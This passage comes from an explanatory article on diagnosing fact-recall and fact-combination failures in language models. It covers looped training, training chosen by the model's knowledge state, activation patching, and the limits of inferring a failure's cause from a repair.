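The paper's main remedy is recurrent-style, or looped, training. The lower four layers and the upper four share one set of parameters, so the model runs its text through the same four layers twice. What the layers learn about looking up a fact on the first pass can then be used on the second, when the input is the bridge. With looping, a GPT-style model answered 97% of the questions whose second fact had appeared only alone and 84% of those where neither fact had appeared in a joined question. On real facts from Wikidata, two looped models scored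 74% to 79% and 62% to 66%. The Wikidata results include no model with ordinary training, so they don't show how much looping helped.

One variant of the repair fixed the diagnosed failure but caused another, which an average over all questions could hide. The researchers trained the upper layers on the facts as they enter the first layer. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% on questions where only the second fact had been the problem. But it fell from more than 80% to about 6% on questions where the first fact, but not the second, had never been joined with another.

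### How far this applies to frontier models

The strongest models don't show the complete failures seen in these experiments. GPT-6 Astra can answer questions that chain several facts without writing out steps, as the Belgrade puzzles showed. But newer models don't always do better. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* reports that Claude Opus 4 answered 31% of two-hop questions without written steps, more than the later Opus 4.5.

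As described earlier, some small models can barely join facts even when the prompt contains them. *Physics of Language Models* also reports trying several mixed designs, other wordings and other kinds of two-hop question, none of which made joining reliable. When such a model fails with a particular fact, the failure is weak evidence about how it stored that fact.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 study of Claude, provides the most direct evidence from a large model. Anthropic reports that a set of internal patterns called the J-space affects how well Claude does on certain tasks. Once the pattern for "France" is active there, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked the J-space, Claude could still converse normally but lost what the company calls higher-order cognitive functions.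 Recalling simple facts doesn't involve the J-space.

This fits the difference between stating a fact and using it, and it suggests that Claude forms the kind of reusable bridge that the small models lacked. But neither this result nor the patching experiments on smaller models explain why a model fails to take into account that the car has to be at the car wash. The questions in the patching experiments all name the relations to look up. Nobody in these studies patched a model that had failed to identify a fact as relevant. For most commercial models, only the developer could run that experiment, because outsiders don't have the parameters.

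### Training chosen by what the model can recall

After the diagnosis described earlier, Jiang and colleagues tested whether knowing the cause of a failure helps to choose the training. They trained their four-billion-parameter model in rounds, using three kinds of material: text that presents the facts, practice at recalling them, and examples that require using them. They retested the model after each round before choosing the next material.

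The main comparison used 600 questions on a company's safety and compliance rules.

| How the researchers chose the training | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Access-focused training, such as recall practice, for every target | 23.17 |
| At random | 29.33 |
| By knowledge state, estimated only once | 39.00 |
| Examples of use for every target | 48.00 |
| All the material at once | 50.50 |
| By weakness alone | 53.75 |
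| By knowledge state, estimated again after each round | 58.92 |

Choosing by knowledge state beat choosing by weakness alone by 5.17 points. The approximate 95% interval is −0.4 to 10.8 points, assuming that each of the 600 questions is scored right or wrong and that the two sets of answers are independent. This interval includes zero, so the advantage is less certain than it looks from the two scores, though comparing the methods question by question might narrow the interval.

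The comparison also doesn't test whether each failure got the right remedy. The "knowledge state" is a profile of the whole model, with scores for abilities such as recall and application, and the researchers used it to choose training for each weak area. The result therefore supports adjusting training to the model's overall profile more than it supports diagnosing individual facts.

The low score for estimating the state only once is a stronger result, since it means an outdated diagnosis was worse than none. A further analysis suggests why. It covered small groups of linked facts whose application questions the model failed both before and after the first round. In 57.1% of these groups, the pattern of which facts the model could recognise or recall had changed. The share of groups in which it recalled all the tested facts rose from 12.2% to 40.9%.

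Some of the patterns may have changed by chance, but chance alone is unlikely to produce such a large rise in recall. In many groups, the training had probably supplied missing facts or made them easier to recall, so that the model now failed only in using them. More training of the same kind would then help little, even though the wrong answers looked the same as before.

### Inferring the cause from a repair

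If training on a fact fixes an error, that doesn't prove the fact was missing, because the training may have helped in some other way. In the first section's example from *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, earlier practice with short requests let a model give new capitals that it had learned only in full sentences. The model answered 1.2% of short requests correctly without practice, 68.1% after practice on other countries paired with the wrong capitals, and 94.4% after practice on currencies. Most of the benefit therefore came from learning how to respond to the request. However, the model practiced before it learned the new capitals, so these figures don't show that practice would repair a model that already fails.

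In the same study, the researchers patched the model without practice as it completed "- Capital of X:", replacing the state just before the answer with one from a full sentence about a different country. The model then gave the right capital for X 95.1% of the time, up from zero. A state from a sentence about a currency worked almost as well (94.6%), while a random state had no effect. The patches didn't contain the capital of X, so the model must have stored it and failed to recall it on request, which training on the capitals could not confirm.

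A repair at one layer can also work when the fault is in another, because an edit can override information stored elsewhere in the model. A successful repair is therefore poor evidence that the fault was in the edited layer. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports that the layers where patching locates a fact don't indicate which layer to edit to change it.

A failed repair doesn't rule out the diagnosis either, because, as with hidden knowledge, researchers can detect information in a model without knowing how to make the model use it. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tested Qwen2.5 7B on medical cases written by physicians. A classifier that read the model's internal states scored hazardous cases above harmless ones 98.2% of the time, but the model's answers flagged only 45.1% of the hazards. These percentages measure different things, so subtracting one from the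 other, as the paper does, doesn't measure the gap between what the states contain and what the answers reflect. Still, the states contained information that the answers often didn't reflect, and the paper reports that methods acting on those states could not correct the errors.

A tester who uses training to check a diagnosis that the model already knows a fact should leave that fact out of the training material.

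| Diagnosed cause | Training to try | Result that supports the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | Statements of the tested facts | The model can now state them, and equal training on other facts doesn't help |
| Recall failure on request | Direct questions about other facts | The model now states the tested facts |
| Recall failure in context | Applied questions that depend on other facts | The model now brings up the tested facts unprompted |
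| Application failure | Worked problems that supply other facts | The model now uses the tested facts correctly when the prompt supplies them |

For the hut problem, the tester might train the model on questions that depend on the melting points of metals, without mentioning water or altitude. If the model then rejects the 95 °C recipe because of the boiling point and still accepts the 85 °C one, it probably already had the fact and needed practice at recalling facts in context. The tester should also try the same training on failures with other diagnoses. If it fixes application failures just as often, it has probably made the model better at such problems in general, and the repair is weak evidence of why the model first got the recipe wrong.
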